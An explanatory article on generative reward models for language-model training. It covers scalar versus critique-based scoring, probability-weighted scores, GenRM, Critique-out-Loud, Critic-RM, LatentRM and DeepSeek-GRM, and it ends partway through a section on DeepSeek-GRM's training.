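# Generative reward models: scoring responses with a written critique and a numeric scale

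## What a reward model does, and what changes when it writes

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's output, so that training can steer that model towards higher-scoring output. Developers of large language models use one late in training, when the language model can already reply to prompts and the aim is to make good replies more probable than mediocre ones. They do this with reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model gives the response a number, called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward responses more likely.

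For some tasks, a short program can score the response by checking the answer to a sum or running code against its tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that such checkers need problems with known answers. A condolence letter or a meeting summary has no answer key. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, add that the criteria for judging such text are also more varied and complex than whether it is correct.

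People cannot grade responses as fast as training produces them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run in which the policy wrote 64 responses to each question, with questions drawn from a pool of about 144,000. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements and train a model to imitate them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this model a proxy because it stands in for preferences that nobody can write down as a formula.

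### The scalar reward model

The human judgements usually come as comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is often easier and more reliable than putting a number on each. Annotators can also rank several responses at once, and a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons.

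The older and still standard design, the scalar reward model, starts from a language model. Developers add a small linear layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and outputs a single real number, r. No text comes out. To learn r from comparisons they use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

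The formula assumes that each response has some positive strength p, and that A wins with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing p as e^r and dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives the sigmoid of r(A) − r(B). Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead means 88%.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the annotator's choice. If the model scores the preferred response two points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred response two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the update raises that response's score and lowers the other's.

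Only differences between scores are meaningful here. Adding 100 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 3.1 is uninformative without another score to compare it with. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would also leave the probabilities unchanged, and nothing in the loss makes a 3.1 on one prompt comparable with a 3.1 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore advises against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality and recommends checking the model on comparisons that were not in its training data.

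The usual method also discards how much better one response is than the other. Annotators often record this, but Lambert reports that most teams reduce it to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta tried to keep the information in Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the score gap inside the sigmoid. If one response was graded 5 and the other 2, the margin was 3, so the model had to score them further apart to reach the same loss. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale.

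A more serious worry is that the model may learn the wrong reasons for annotators' preferences. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains how. If many of the preferred responses in the data happen to be detailed or polite, the model may learn to reward detail and politeness everywhere, including on prompts where the annotator chose for some other reason. The model outputs only a number, so readers can't tell when this has happened.

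### The same job done in writing

A generative reward model needs no extra layer. It is a language model that receives the prompt, the response and some instructions for judging, and produces its verdict as text. Take an invented case. A user wants to know how to store a loaf of bread so that it lasts the week. The policy's response is to keep it in a bag on the counter for two or three days, then slice and freeze the rest, and to avoid the fridge because the cold air dries bread out. The generative reward model, working on a scale from 1 to 10, writes:

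> The advice is sound and easy to act on. The reason for avoiding the fridge is off: bread goes stale there mainly because its starch recrystallises faster in the cold, not because it dries out. The mistake does not change what the user should do.
>
> Score: 7

A few lines of code extract the score of 7 from the generative model's text and use it as the reward. A scalar model returns only a number for the same response, such as 1.83.

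A developer who finds that badly sourced answers keep getting high rewards can read the critiques to see which qualities earned praise. The developer can also change the criteria by editing the written instructions. With an instruction to grade factual accuracy alone, the bread answer's score should fall below 7. A scalar model would need new preference data to make the same shift. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe two systems that rely on this flexibility. Prometheus 2 grades against criteria that the user supplies, and RewardAnything is trained to follow whatever principles appear in its prompt. They also caution that if the criteria leave out an important requirement, the score can be misleading even when the critique is fluent.

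The other gain is that a developer can sample several judgements of the same answer and combine them. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a second critique of the bread answer might cover something else and end in a 6 or an 8. Liu, Wang and colleagues combine the judgements by adding up the scores. Running a scalar model again on the same text doesn't help, because it returns the same number.

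Writing a critique takes more computation. A scalar model processes the prompt and response once, while a generative model must then also produce its critique one token at a time. The short critique above is around 60 tokens. At that length, judging the 64 responses that DeepSeek sampled for each question would take nearly 4,000 tokens of critique per question, and judges that reason at length write far more. Liu, Xu and colleagues list higher latency among the practical obstacles to deploying these models, and suggest lighter checkers, or a cascade of them, where volume is high.

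The other drawback is that the score is a coarse integer instead of a real number, so two answers of slightly different quality may well both get a 7. *Think, then Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for video, explains that integer scores also make the judge harder to train. The usual fine-tuning loss treats "4" and "5" as unrelated vocabulary entries, so writing 4 when the right score was 5 is penalized about as much as writing 1. Reinforcement learning makes a wrong score less probable without indicating whether the right one is higher or lower. The Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, acts on a continuous number and always pushes it either up or down.

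How much this coarseness hurts depends on how developers extract the score from the text, since some methods give finer scores than the printed digit. It also depends on how many of the ten values the judge uses, which is often only a few. Some designs avoid integer scores. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes "semi-scalar" models, which write a critique and also output a real number from an added layer.

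### Pointwise scores, pairwise verdicts and Likert's format

The bread example uses pointwise scoring, which gives each response its own score. Pairwise scoring compares two responses and picks the better one, sometimes also rating how much better it is. A well-known pairwise prompt, which Lambert reproduces, comes from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. Under this prompt, the judge must write a short explanation and then finish with A, B or a tie, and must not let the order or length of the responses influence the decision.

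The terms "pointwise" and "pairwise" describe what a model outputs, not what it learned from or how many responses it reads at once. A scalar reward model learns from pairs but scores pointwise. The generative model that Liu, Wang and colleagues trained can read several responses together and still give each one its own score. They chose this form because it handles one response, two or many in the same way, whereas a pairwise judge can't assess a single response and needs an extra procedure for more than two. Pointwise scoring also requires fewer judgements. Scoring eight responses one by one takes eight, while comparing every pair takes 28. However, a pairwise judge can directly compare two responses with a small difference that separate scoring might miss by giving both a 7.

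Papers on these models often call their short integer scales "Likert scales", after Rensis Likert, an American social psychologist who published a method for measuring attitudes in 1932. His respondents read a series of statements, called items, and marked one of five ordered options for each, from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove". Likert considered the options beside a single item to be the response format, and the scale to be the result of the responses to a whole set of items, usually eight or more.

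Model judges borrow the rating format but mostly don't add up several items to form a scale. Eight items with five options each give totals from 8 to 40, which is 33 possible values, and a careless mark on one item has little effect on the total. With a single item, there are only five possible values, and a careless mark determines the whole result. Scores on a single item are also only guaranteed to be in order. Statisticians have long disputed whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and averaging scores assumes that it is.

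The verbal labels are meant to define what each number means. In Lambert's example for rating a single response, 1 means "very poor", incorrect or unhelpful; 3 means acceptable but nothing special; and 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful. The same integers can also record a comparison of two responses, A and B, with 1 for "A is much better", 3 for a tie and 5 for "B is much better". A 5 may therefore mean an excellent response in one dataset and a clear win for B in another. Anthropic's early preference data used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties.

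### Two uses of the score, and one test

The simplest use of a score is best-of-N selection. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The language model's weights do not change. All that matters is which response scores highest, so scores of 3, 5 and 9 select the same response as 3, 5 and 6. Rejection sampling, a related method, fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring responses. Lambert reports that successful implementations have generated 10 to 30 responses per prompt, sometimes more.

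Training on the score directly takes more machinery. The method that recurs most in work on generative reward models is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, judges each response against an expected reward, and a second network, typically about as large as the policy, has to learn to predict that expectation. GRPO drops the second network. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the group serves as its own yardstick:

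advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token of a response receives that response's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, while a separate penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from a reference copy. Suppose four responses score 6, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. These advantages make the fourth response more likely and the first less likely, while the zeros for the two middle responses don't push the policy either way. With GRPO and a learned reward model, DeepSeek raised its 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

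Scores of 60, 70, 70 and 80 would have produced the same advantages. The formula cancels any constant added to all the scores and any common multiplier, which suits a scalar reward model because its scores have no fixed zero. *DeepSeekMath* similarly argues that a group-relative method fits reward models because developers train them on comparisons between answers to the same question. For a generative model, stretching the scale from 1–5 to 1–10 therefore achieves nothing if the judge just doubles its scores. The longer scale helps only if the judge gives different scores to responses that used to get the same one.

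Reward-model benchmarks mostly measure how often a model picks the better of two or more responses when the right choice is already known. Researchers disagree about whether generative or scalar models do this better. Lambert writes that generative models tend to trail scalar ones, while Liu, Xu and colleagues find that generative models typically do better in some reasoning tasks when both kinds start from the same base model. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. In figures that Liu, Wang and colleagues compiled in 2025, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B beat GPT-4o, a general model acting as a judge, by 94.1 to 86.7 on RewardBench, but lost to it by 60.2 to 73.8 on the RMB benchmark. The same-base comparison is the fairer test of the two designs, though it covers only reasoning.

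Liu, Xu and colleagues caution that high accuracy may not carry over to best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning either. One reason, for GRPO, is that the update in its formula depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, while a benchmark of this kind records only which score is higher.

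## Four ways to turn a written judgement into a number

The gap between two scores depends partly on how developers get each score out of the judge. The obvious way is to have the judge print an integer. Software can instead use the probabilities that the language model computes for every token it might print next. Developers can also add back the scalar model's extra output layer and apply it to the critique.

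### The written integer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains an early template for grading a single answer, as well as the pairwise prompt that Lambert reproduces. With the single-answer template, the judge writes a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10, and that integer is the score.

MT-Bench has 80 questions of two turns each, so GPT-4 gave each chatbot 160 ratings, which were averaged into a final score. GPT-4 scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and the open model Vicuna-13B scored 6.39. Averaging 160 integers can reveal small differences between chatbots even though each rating is coarse, but a reward model scoring one response doesn't have that many ratings to average.

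Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with human judgement by converting the ratings into preferences: the higher-rated answer wins, and equal ratings are a tie. On first-turn answers, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, whether it rated the answers separately or compared them directly. The experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, GPT-4's agreement with the experts fell to 60% for ratings and 66% for direct comparisons, where guessing would give 33%. The ratings produced more ties, so GPT-4 and the human both named a winner in 58% of votes, compared with 64% for direct comparisons.

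Asking a model to explain its judgement before scoring does not guarantee a sound explanation. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt. This fell to 6 when it was told to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate session and was shown that solution while grading. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but seeing the wrong answer misled it. Current models are far better at mathematics than those of 2023, but a score read from the end of a critique still reflects the critique's errors.

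### The probability-weighted score

Just before it prints a score, the judge has a probability for each value on the scale. Suppose it is scoring two responses from 1 to 10, and its probabilities are these:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 7 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Probability of 8 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Probability of 9 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Written integer | 8 | 8 |
| Probability-weighted score | 8.20 | 7.65 |

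With the usual setting for reproducible output, the judge prints the likeliest token, which statisticians call the mode of the distribution. Both responses get an 8. The probability-weighted score is the mean instead:

score = Σ s × P(s), summed over every score s on the scale

The probability-weighted average is 7 × 0.10 + 8 × 0.60 + 9 × 0.30 = 8.20 for A and 7 × 0.40 + 8 × 0.55 + 9 × 0.05 = 7.65 for B. The judge gave 9 a higher probability than 7 for A and a lower one for B, which the printed digit doesn't show.

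Sampling the digit would recover some of this. With one sample each, A would score higher 52.5% of the time, B would score higher 9% of the time, and they would tie 38.5% of the time. Averages over many samples would converge on 8.20 and 7.65, but slowly. After 16 samples each, the estimate of the 0.55 gap would still have a standard error of about 0.2. Reading the probabilities gives the exact means in one pass.

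*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to grading machine-written text such as summaries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the procedure. The judge first writes a list of evaluation steps for the task, such as how to assess a summary's coherence. It then reads the prompt, the steps and the response, and software averages the scores 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Dividing by 5 puts the result between 0.2 and 1. According to the guide, these scores correlate better with human ratings than those from direct prompting, particularly for qualities like coherence and consistency. The evaluation steps describe the task in general, so the judge scores a response without first writing a critique of it.

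*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in fine-tuned models, still uses this technique. It has GPT-4o grade responses from 0 to 100 and averages all 101 values, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gives "30" a probability of 60% and "40" a probability of 40%, the response scores 34. Scales this long need care because some models split "40" into the tokens "4" and "0", which makes it hard to tell from the first token whether the score is 4, 40 or 47. The method also needs access to the token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

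How much does the mean improve on the mode? Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, ran the comparison with four judges: GPT-4o and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The judges scored from 1 to 9, and the test was whether the response that people preferred came out ahead. A tie earned half a point. Across 120 combinations of judge, judging format, prompt and test set, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92. For pointwise scoring on RewardBench, the accuracies in per cent were:

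| Judge | Mode, brief reasoning first | Mean, brief reasoning first | Mode, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement seems to come from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's printed scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the right response on 72% of those. A tie counts as half a point, so getting 0.72 instead on 17% of pairs adds about 3.7 points of accuracy, out of a total improvement of 4.0. Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35% of pairs and the mean was right on 69% of those, which accounts for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points it gained.

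Other results from the same study are consistent with this interpretation. Rounding the mean to the nearest integer reintroduces ties, and accuracy without reasoning drops to 85.2% for GPT-4o and 75.0% for Llama. Extending the scale to 99 points did not reliably reduce ties between printed integers either. Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24% of pairs, but GPT-4o's rose from 17% to 20%. Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried lowering each response's score according to how much probability lay below its mean, which penalizes responses with some chance of a very bad score. This raised Llama's accuracy slightly, from 79.3% to 79.9%.

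*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for the same practice. It proves that two probability distributions over the scores can lead to the same printed integer but have different means, as with responses A and B above. The theorem doesn't establish how common such pairs are. The mean also discards information. A judge that puts all its probability on 8 and a judge that splits its probability equally between 7 and 9 both give a mean of 8.0, so the paper's claim that its score preserves the full entropy of the judgement is too strong.

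The experiments measure how often a judge contradicts itself. The judge scores two responses separately and also compares them directly. The results conflict if they disagree, including when the scores are equal but the comparison picks a clear winner. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, *TrustJudge* reduced conflicts from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%. Averaging over scores and using a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of 5, both contributed to the drop. Some exact ties remained.

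Wang, Song and colleagues also criticise G-Eval for not rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. A judge may put some probability on tokens that are not scores, such as the first word of a sentence. If a tenth of the probability for response A went to such tokens and the rest kept its proportions, A's unscaled sum would be 7.38, below B's 7.65, for a reason unrelated to A's quality. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* avoids this by dividing by the total probability of the score tokens.

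### The probability of "Yes"

When a response is either right or wrong, the scale can shrink to two words. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, worked on problems of this kind, mostly school mathematics. Their judge, called GenRM, reads a problem and a proposed solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Its score is the probability of one token:

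score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, question)

This gives a number anywhere between 0 and 1 without an added output layer. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss on equal numbers of correct solutions, labelled "Yes", and incorrect ones, labelled "No". Adding examples of the model writing correct solutions itself also made it a better judge, as long as there weren't too many.

A second version, GenRM-CoT, checks the solution step by step in writing before it answers the question. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the usual name for reasoning that a model writes out.) Since one chain of reasoning may contain a mistake, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 of them and averaged:

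score = (1/32) × Σ P("Yes" | problem, solution, rationale i, question)

They call this majority voting, though it averages probabilities and does not count verdicts.

The step-by-step version needs written checks to learn from. For the mathematics problems, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote them, and the researchers kept only those that ended in the right verdict. That filter is weak, because a model guessing between "Yes" and "No" will be right half the time, even if its reasoning is worthless. So the researchers also gave Gemini a solution that reached the right answer to refer to as it wrote each check. They left this solution out of the training examples, since GenRM would have to work without one.

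When GenRM-CoT chose among several solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 73% to 93.4%. A good part of any such rise comes from having several attempts to choose from, so a fairer measure is the margin over a scalar verifier that picks from the same solutions. On college mathematics, Gemini solved 47.6% of problems with one attempt, 53.0% when a scalar verifier picked the best of 32, and 56.1% when GenRM-CoT did. Both verifiers had trained only on grade-school problems. GenRM without reasoning did about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better, so GenRM-CoT's advantage came from the written checks and the averaging, not from reading the score off a word.

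In one of the paper's examples, a word problem prices two streaming services at $10 *each*, and a wrong solution counts $10 for the pair. The scalar verifier gave the solution a score of 0.999. GenRM-CoT's checks caught the missing $10, and it gave the solution 0.0015.

*Generative Verifiers* used its verifier only to choose among finished solutions and left reinforcement learning to future work. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) used a verifier's confidence as the reward for reinforcement learning in domains beyond mathematics and code. Its verifier compares each response with a reference answer and is trained without written step-by-step rationales.

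The method works less well when quality is a matter of degree. The bread answer gave sound advice with one wrong explanation, so neither "Yes" nor "No" is a good reply to "Is the answer correct?" A probability of 0.7 for "Yes" could mean that the judge rates the answer as mostly good, or that it is uncertain whether the answer is good.

### What happens to the probabilities after reasoning

Reading token probabilities is useful only if the judge's probability is still spread over several scores when it reaches the score. A judge that has just written three paragraphs on a serious error, and concluded that the response deserves a 4, will put almost all its probability on "4". The weighted average will then be 4.0 or very near it, which adds almost nothing to the printed integer.

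Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much reasoning narrows a judge's score distribution. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses without reasoning, the standard deviation of the distribution was about 0.8 of a point on the nine-point scale. After a brief explanation it was about 0.3. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 0.8 and 0.5. Dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean score by 6.5 percentage points on average across the four judges, and that of the mode by only 1.4. Their prompt asked for a brief explanation, and longer reasoning gives a judge more text in which to settle on a score before stating it.

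The published examples from *Generative Verifiers* suggest the same thing about "Yes" and "No". For two other wrong solutions, the averages over 32 rationales were 0.2498 and 0.438, very close to 8/32 (0.25) and 14/32 (0.4375). Averages would land on such fractions if nearly every rationale ended with a probability of "Yes" close to 0 or 1, with 8 of the 32 close to 1 for the first solution and 14 for the second. Two examples can't establish a rule, but if the pattern is general, a single reasoned judgement is nearly binary, and the fine gradation comes almost entirely from averaging many judgements.

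The judge's uncertainty has moved rather than vanished. Statisticians split the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a critique + variance between critiques

When a judge model gives a score without reasoning first, the uncertainty in the score shows up in the probabilities of the score tokens. When it writes a critique first, those probabilities show little of the uncertainty, and most of it comes from which critique the model happened to write. Suppose 40% of a judge's critiques spot a flaw and end in a confident 7, while the other 60% miss it and end in a confident 8. The average score is 7.6, but any single critique gives about 7 or 8, even if the score is weighted by the token probabilities. Estimating the average requires sampling several critiques.

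This also helps to explain why the two studies seem to disagree about reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that it helped a lot, while Wang, Zhang and Choi found that it usually hurt pointwise and pairwise scoring when they used the mean. GenRM-CoT was trained on written checks and averaged 32 of them, whereas the other study used general-purpose prompting and a single explanation per judgement. With only one explanation from a small model, the judge loses its spread of probabilities and may not gain enough insight to make up for it. The subject matter doesn't explain the disagreement, since Llama-3.1-8B did worse with reasoning even on RewardBench's reasoning problems, scoring 70.2% with it and 81.9% without it. Reasoning did help most of the judges when they only had to name the better of two responses. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench pairs.

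If a developer wants long critiques, token probabilities are a poor source of finer scores. One alternative is voting over many critiques, which takes many times as much compute.

### A critique followed by a scalar layer

Another alternative is to keep the critique and stop asking for the score in words. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, built a model with two outputs. The language-model output writes a critique of the response. An output layer like the scalar model's then computes the reward, with the critique as part of its input:

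reward = r(prompt, response, critique)

This is the semi-scalar design from Wu's survey. Its scores can take any value, so exact ties almost never occur. Developers can train it with the Bradley–Terry loss, but a score no longer means anything by itself.

Training takes three steps and uses prompts with two responses each. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, has marked the better response and written a critique of both.

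1. The model learns to write critiques by imitating those of the larger model.
2. It writes its own critiques of every response, and these replace the larger model's critiques in the data.
3. The scalar layer is added, and the whole model trains on the new data with a combined loss: the Bradley–Terry loss plus λ times the loss for writing critiques, where λ is a weight that the developers tune. The second term keeps the model from forgetting how to write critiques.

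Critique-out-Loud scored higher on RewardBench than scalar models trained from the same base on the same preferences, by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion. The gains were smaller in best-of-N selection, where each reward model chose among 16 responses to difficult prompts from the ArenaHard benchmark. Critique-out-Loud raised the win rate over the scalar model's choices by 1.84 points at the smaller size and 0.89 at the larger. Llama-3.1-405B both labelled the training data and judged the wins, so these win-rate gains partly measure how well each reward model learned to predict its preferences.

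Much of the gain depends on the second training step. When Ankner and colleagues skipped it and trained the scalar layer on the larger model's critiques, RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points at the smaller size (8 billion parameters) and 3.03 at the larger. The scalar layer had been trained on better critiques than it would receive in use. At the smaller size, the loss exceeds the entire gain, which would put the model about a point below one that writes no critiques.

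Sampling many critiques and averaging their rewards helped GenRM-CoT a lot but did little here. With up to 16 critiques per response, accuracy rose only on reasoning problems, by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. Among these problems, accuracy rose steadily only for those with the shortest solutions, of one or two sentences. For problems with longer solutions, it fell after eight critiques. Averaging did not improve best-of-N selection.

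A plausible explanation is that the scalar layer barely responds to differences between critiques. Averaging helps by cancelling out the variation those differences cause, so it has little effect when that variation is small. Suppose the layer gives one response 1.9 and another 1.1, and a different critique would move either score by about 0.05. The first response scores higher with a single critique and would still score higher after averaging over a thousand. The Bradley–Terry loss allows this because the network receives the prompt and the response as well as the critique, and the loss falls whenever the preferred response scores higher, whichever text the layer relied on.

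The critiques must affect the layer's output, because training it on another model's critiques did harm. The output may depend on their general style and content but change little with the modest differences among 16 critiques by the same model. The sampling temperature, which controls how much the text varies at random, was also fairly low at 0.5. Liu, Wang and colleagues later compared how much extra sampling helps Critique-out-Loud and their own DeepSeek-GRM, which the next section covers.

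#### Critic-RM: better critiques without a larger model

Critique-out-Loud needs a stronger model to learn from, which the developers of the strongest models don't have. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed that requirement with Critic-RM, described in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*. Their model, Llama-3.1-70B, writes ten critiques of each response, each ending in a score from 1 to 10. They drop a pair of responses from the training data unless the one people preferred has the higher average score. The model then either merges the remaining critiques into summaries or grades them from 1 to 10 and keeps the best two. The written scores only filter the training data, and a scalar layer produces the reward.

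Yu and colleagues also trained the model only on critiques in the first pass. Models get better at writing critiques with repeated passes over varied examples, while a scalar layer tends to overfit after more than one pass. During the second pass, the weight on the critique loss falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 as the weight on the preference loss rises from 0 to 0.9. Keeping the weights constant or reversing the order gave worse results.

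On RewardBench, a scalar model trained on the same preference data scored 86.4%, a re-implementation of Critique-out-Loud scored 87.6%, and Critic-RM with the graded critiques scored 90.5%. With a tenth of the data, Critic-RM scored 87.5%. Some of its advantage comes from cleaner data rather than from critiques, since the filter also removes mislabelled or doubtful pairs. The researchers found that removing noisy pairs improves an ordinary scalar model too.

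Averaging over 32 critiques added 0.5 points to Critic-RM and 0.9 to the re-implemented Critique-out-Loud, whose accuracy on safety prompts rose from 89.0% to 91.5%. That is more than Ankner and colleagues saw. The sampling temperature was higher this time, at 0.95, which should make the critiques differ more. The gains are still small given that the model has to write 32 critiques instead of one.

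#### Training the reasoning and the scalar layer together

In both systems, the model learns to write critiques by imitating text that a larger model wrote or that passed a filter. Neither checks whether a given critique helps the scalar layer get the preference right. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains the critiques to do this. Its system, LatentRM, has a generator that reads all the candidate responses to a prompt, writes its own criteria, evaluates each response and gives each a written score from 0.0 to 10.0. A scalar model, which begins as a copy of the generator with a new output layer, then reads everything the generator wrote.

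The scalar model produces its output at the token just before each written score. A language model predicts the first digit of the score from its internal state at the same position. A probability-weighted score and a LatentRM reward therefore come from the same point in the text, but the first is calculated from probabilities over the vocabulary and the second by a layer that outputs a single real number.

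The two parts learn together by maximising

average over reasoning traces z of log P(human ranking | responses, z)

where P comes from the scalar rewards, through an extension of the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. The scalar model learns by ordinary gradient descent. The generator can't, because picking words at random breaks the chain of derivatives, so it learns by reinforcement. It writes eight evaluations of the same responses, and each one's reward is the log-probability that the scalar model, having read it, gives to the human ranking. The eight rewards minus their average decide which evaluations become more likely. An evaluation succeeds if it leads the scalar model to the right order, even when its own written scores are wrong.

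Lee and colleagues compared this with three alternatives built on the same 4-billion-parameter model. The first was a plain scalar model. The second was a generative model trained by reinforcement learning to write scores that match the human ranking. The third, "multitask", had both parts, but its generator learned from the accuracy of its written scores. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings, with 1 for a perfect match. The last two columns of the table give accuracy in per cent on unfamiliar benchmarks.

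| Model | Kendall's tau, familiar data | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Generative, written scores | 0.588 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Multitask | 0.706 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

The plain scalar model did better than the generative one on familiar data but much worse on RM-Bench, which includes pairs designed to mislead a judge that rewards style. A model that combined reasoning with a scalar layer beat both. Training the two parts towards one goal added only 0.2 to 1.1 points on the unfamiliar benchmarks. Each model was trained only once, so differences this small may not replicate.

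When the generator's written scores put the responses in the wrong order, LatentRM's scalar layer often corrected them, and did so much more than the multitask version. The two versions have the same architecture and read the same responses, so the difference must come from how they were trained. Reading the responses and ignoring the reasoning could in principle produce such corrections, but it wouldn't explain why LatentRM made more of them. An evaluation can evidently contain the evidence for the right ranking even when its final scores are wrong.

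Finally, they used each reward model to train a policy with GRPO for 100 steps, and had another model compare the policies' responses, correcting for length. The policy trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the one trained with the scalar model, 56.9% against the untrained starting point, and 51.5% against the one trained with plain written scores. The last figure is hard to distinguish from an even split, because the comparisons used 200 prompts from each of five test sets, which leaves a sampling error of about 1.6 points. On this evidence, reasoning before scoring made a clear difference to the trained policy, but replacing the written score with a real number made no clear difference.

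## DeepSeek-GRM: self-written principles, a critique and scores from 1 to 10

Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University kept the score as a written integer and tried to improve the judgement behind it. Their model, DeepSeek-GRM, first writes criteria for a good answer to the specific prompt, then judges the responses. The main version has 27 billion parameters and starts from Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. The researchers call the criteria "principles" and their training method Self-Principled Critique Tuning.

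### From a prompt to a row of integers

DeepSeek-GRM reads a prompt, one or more responses and a fixed set of instructions. It writes criteria for this prompt, with a weight for each, then a critique of every response against them, and finally an integer from 1 to 10 for each response. Suppose a second response to the question about bread tells the user to keep the loaf in the fridge all week. An invented output for the two responses might read:

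> Criteria: the advice keeps the bread good for a week (50%); the reasons are correct (30%); the steps are easy to follow (20%).
>
> Critique: Response 1 covers the whole week, because frozen slices keep well, but gives a wrong reason for avoiding the fridge. Response 2 is clear and brief. A fridge slows mould but turns bread stale quickly, so the advice works against what the user wants.
>
> Scores: 7, 4

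Software extracts the 7 and the 4 without multiplying anything by the weights. The weights are only part of the model's context when it picks an overall score, and it may follow them loosely. Under the instructions, the model should score strictly, giving a 1 to a response that meets none of the criteria, a 6 to one that meets some of them and a 10 to one that meets them perfectly.

The idea of writing new criteria each time came from a preliminary experiment. Liu, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge Chat Hard, a part of RewardBench with pairs that are easy to get wrong. It picked the right response 76.1% of the time with no criteria and 75.9% of the time with criteria it had written itself. When the researchers kept only the criteria that had led to scores agreeing with the known answer, accuracy rose to 77.8%.

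Chat Hard has 456 pairs, so the drop of 0.2 points is about one pair and the rise of 1.7 points is about eight. The filter also needed the answer key, which a judge in real use doesn't have. Good criteria helped somewhat, but GPT-4o did not reliably write them when asked. This gave the researchers a reason to train, and they made the criteria part of the model's own output so that training could favour the ones that lead to right verdicts.

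### First stage: rejective fine-tuning

In the first stage, the model learns by imitating written judgements. A language model judges the same responses several times, and the researchers discard every judgement that doesn't score the best response above all the others. They also discard any prompt for which all the judgements were correct, because it is too easy to teach the model much.

This leaves nothing to learn from when every judgement of a prompt is wrong, and the model most needs help on those prompts. For them, the researchers used hinted sampling, in which they added a line to the input naming the best response and had the model judge again. Most judgements are then correct.

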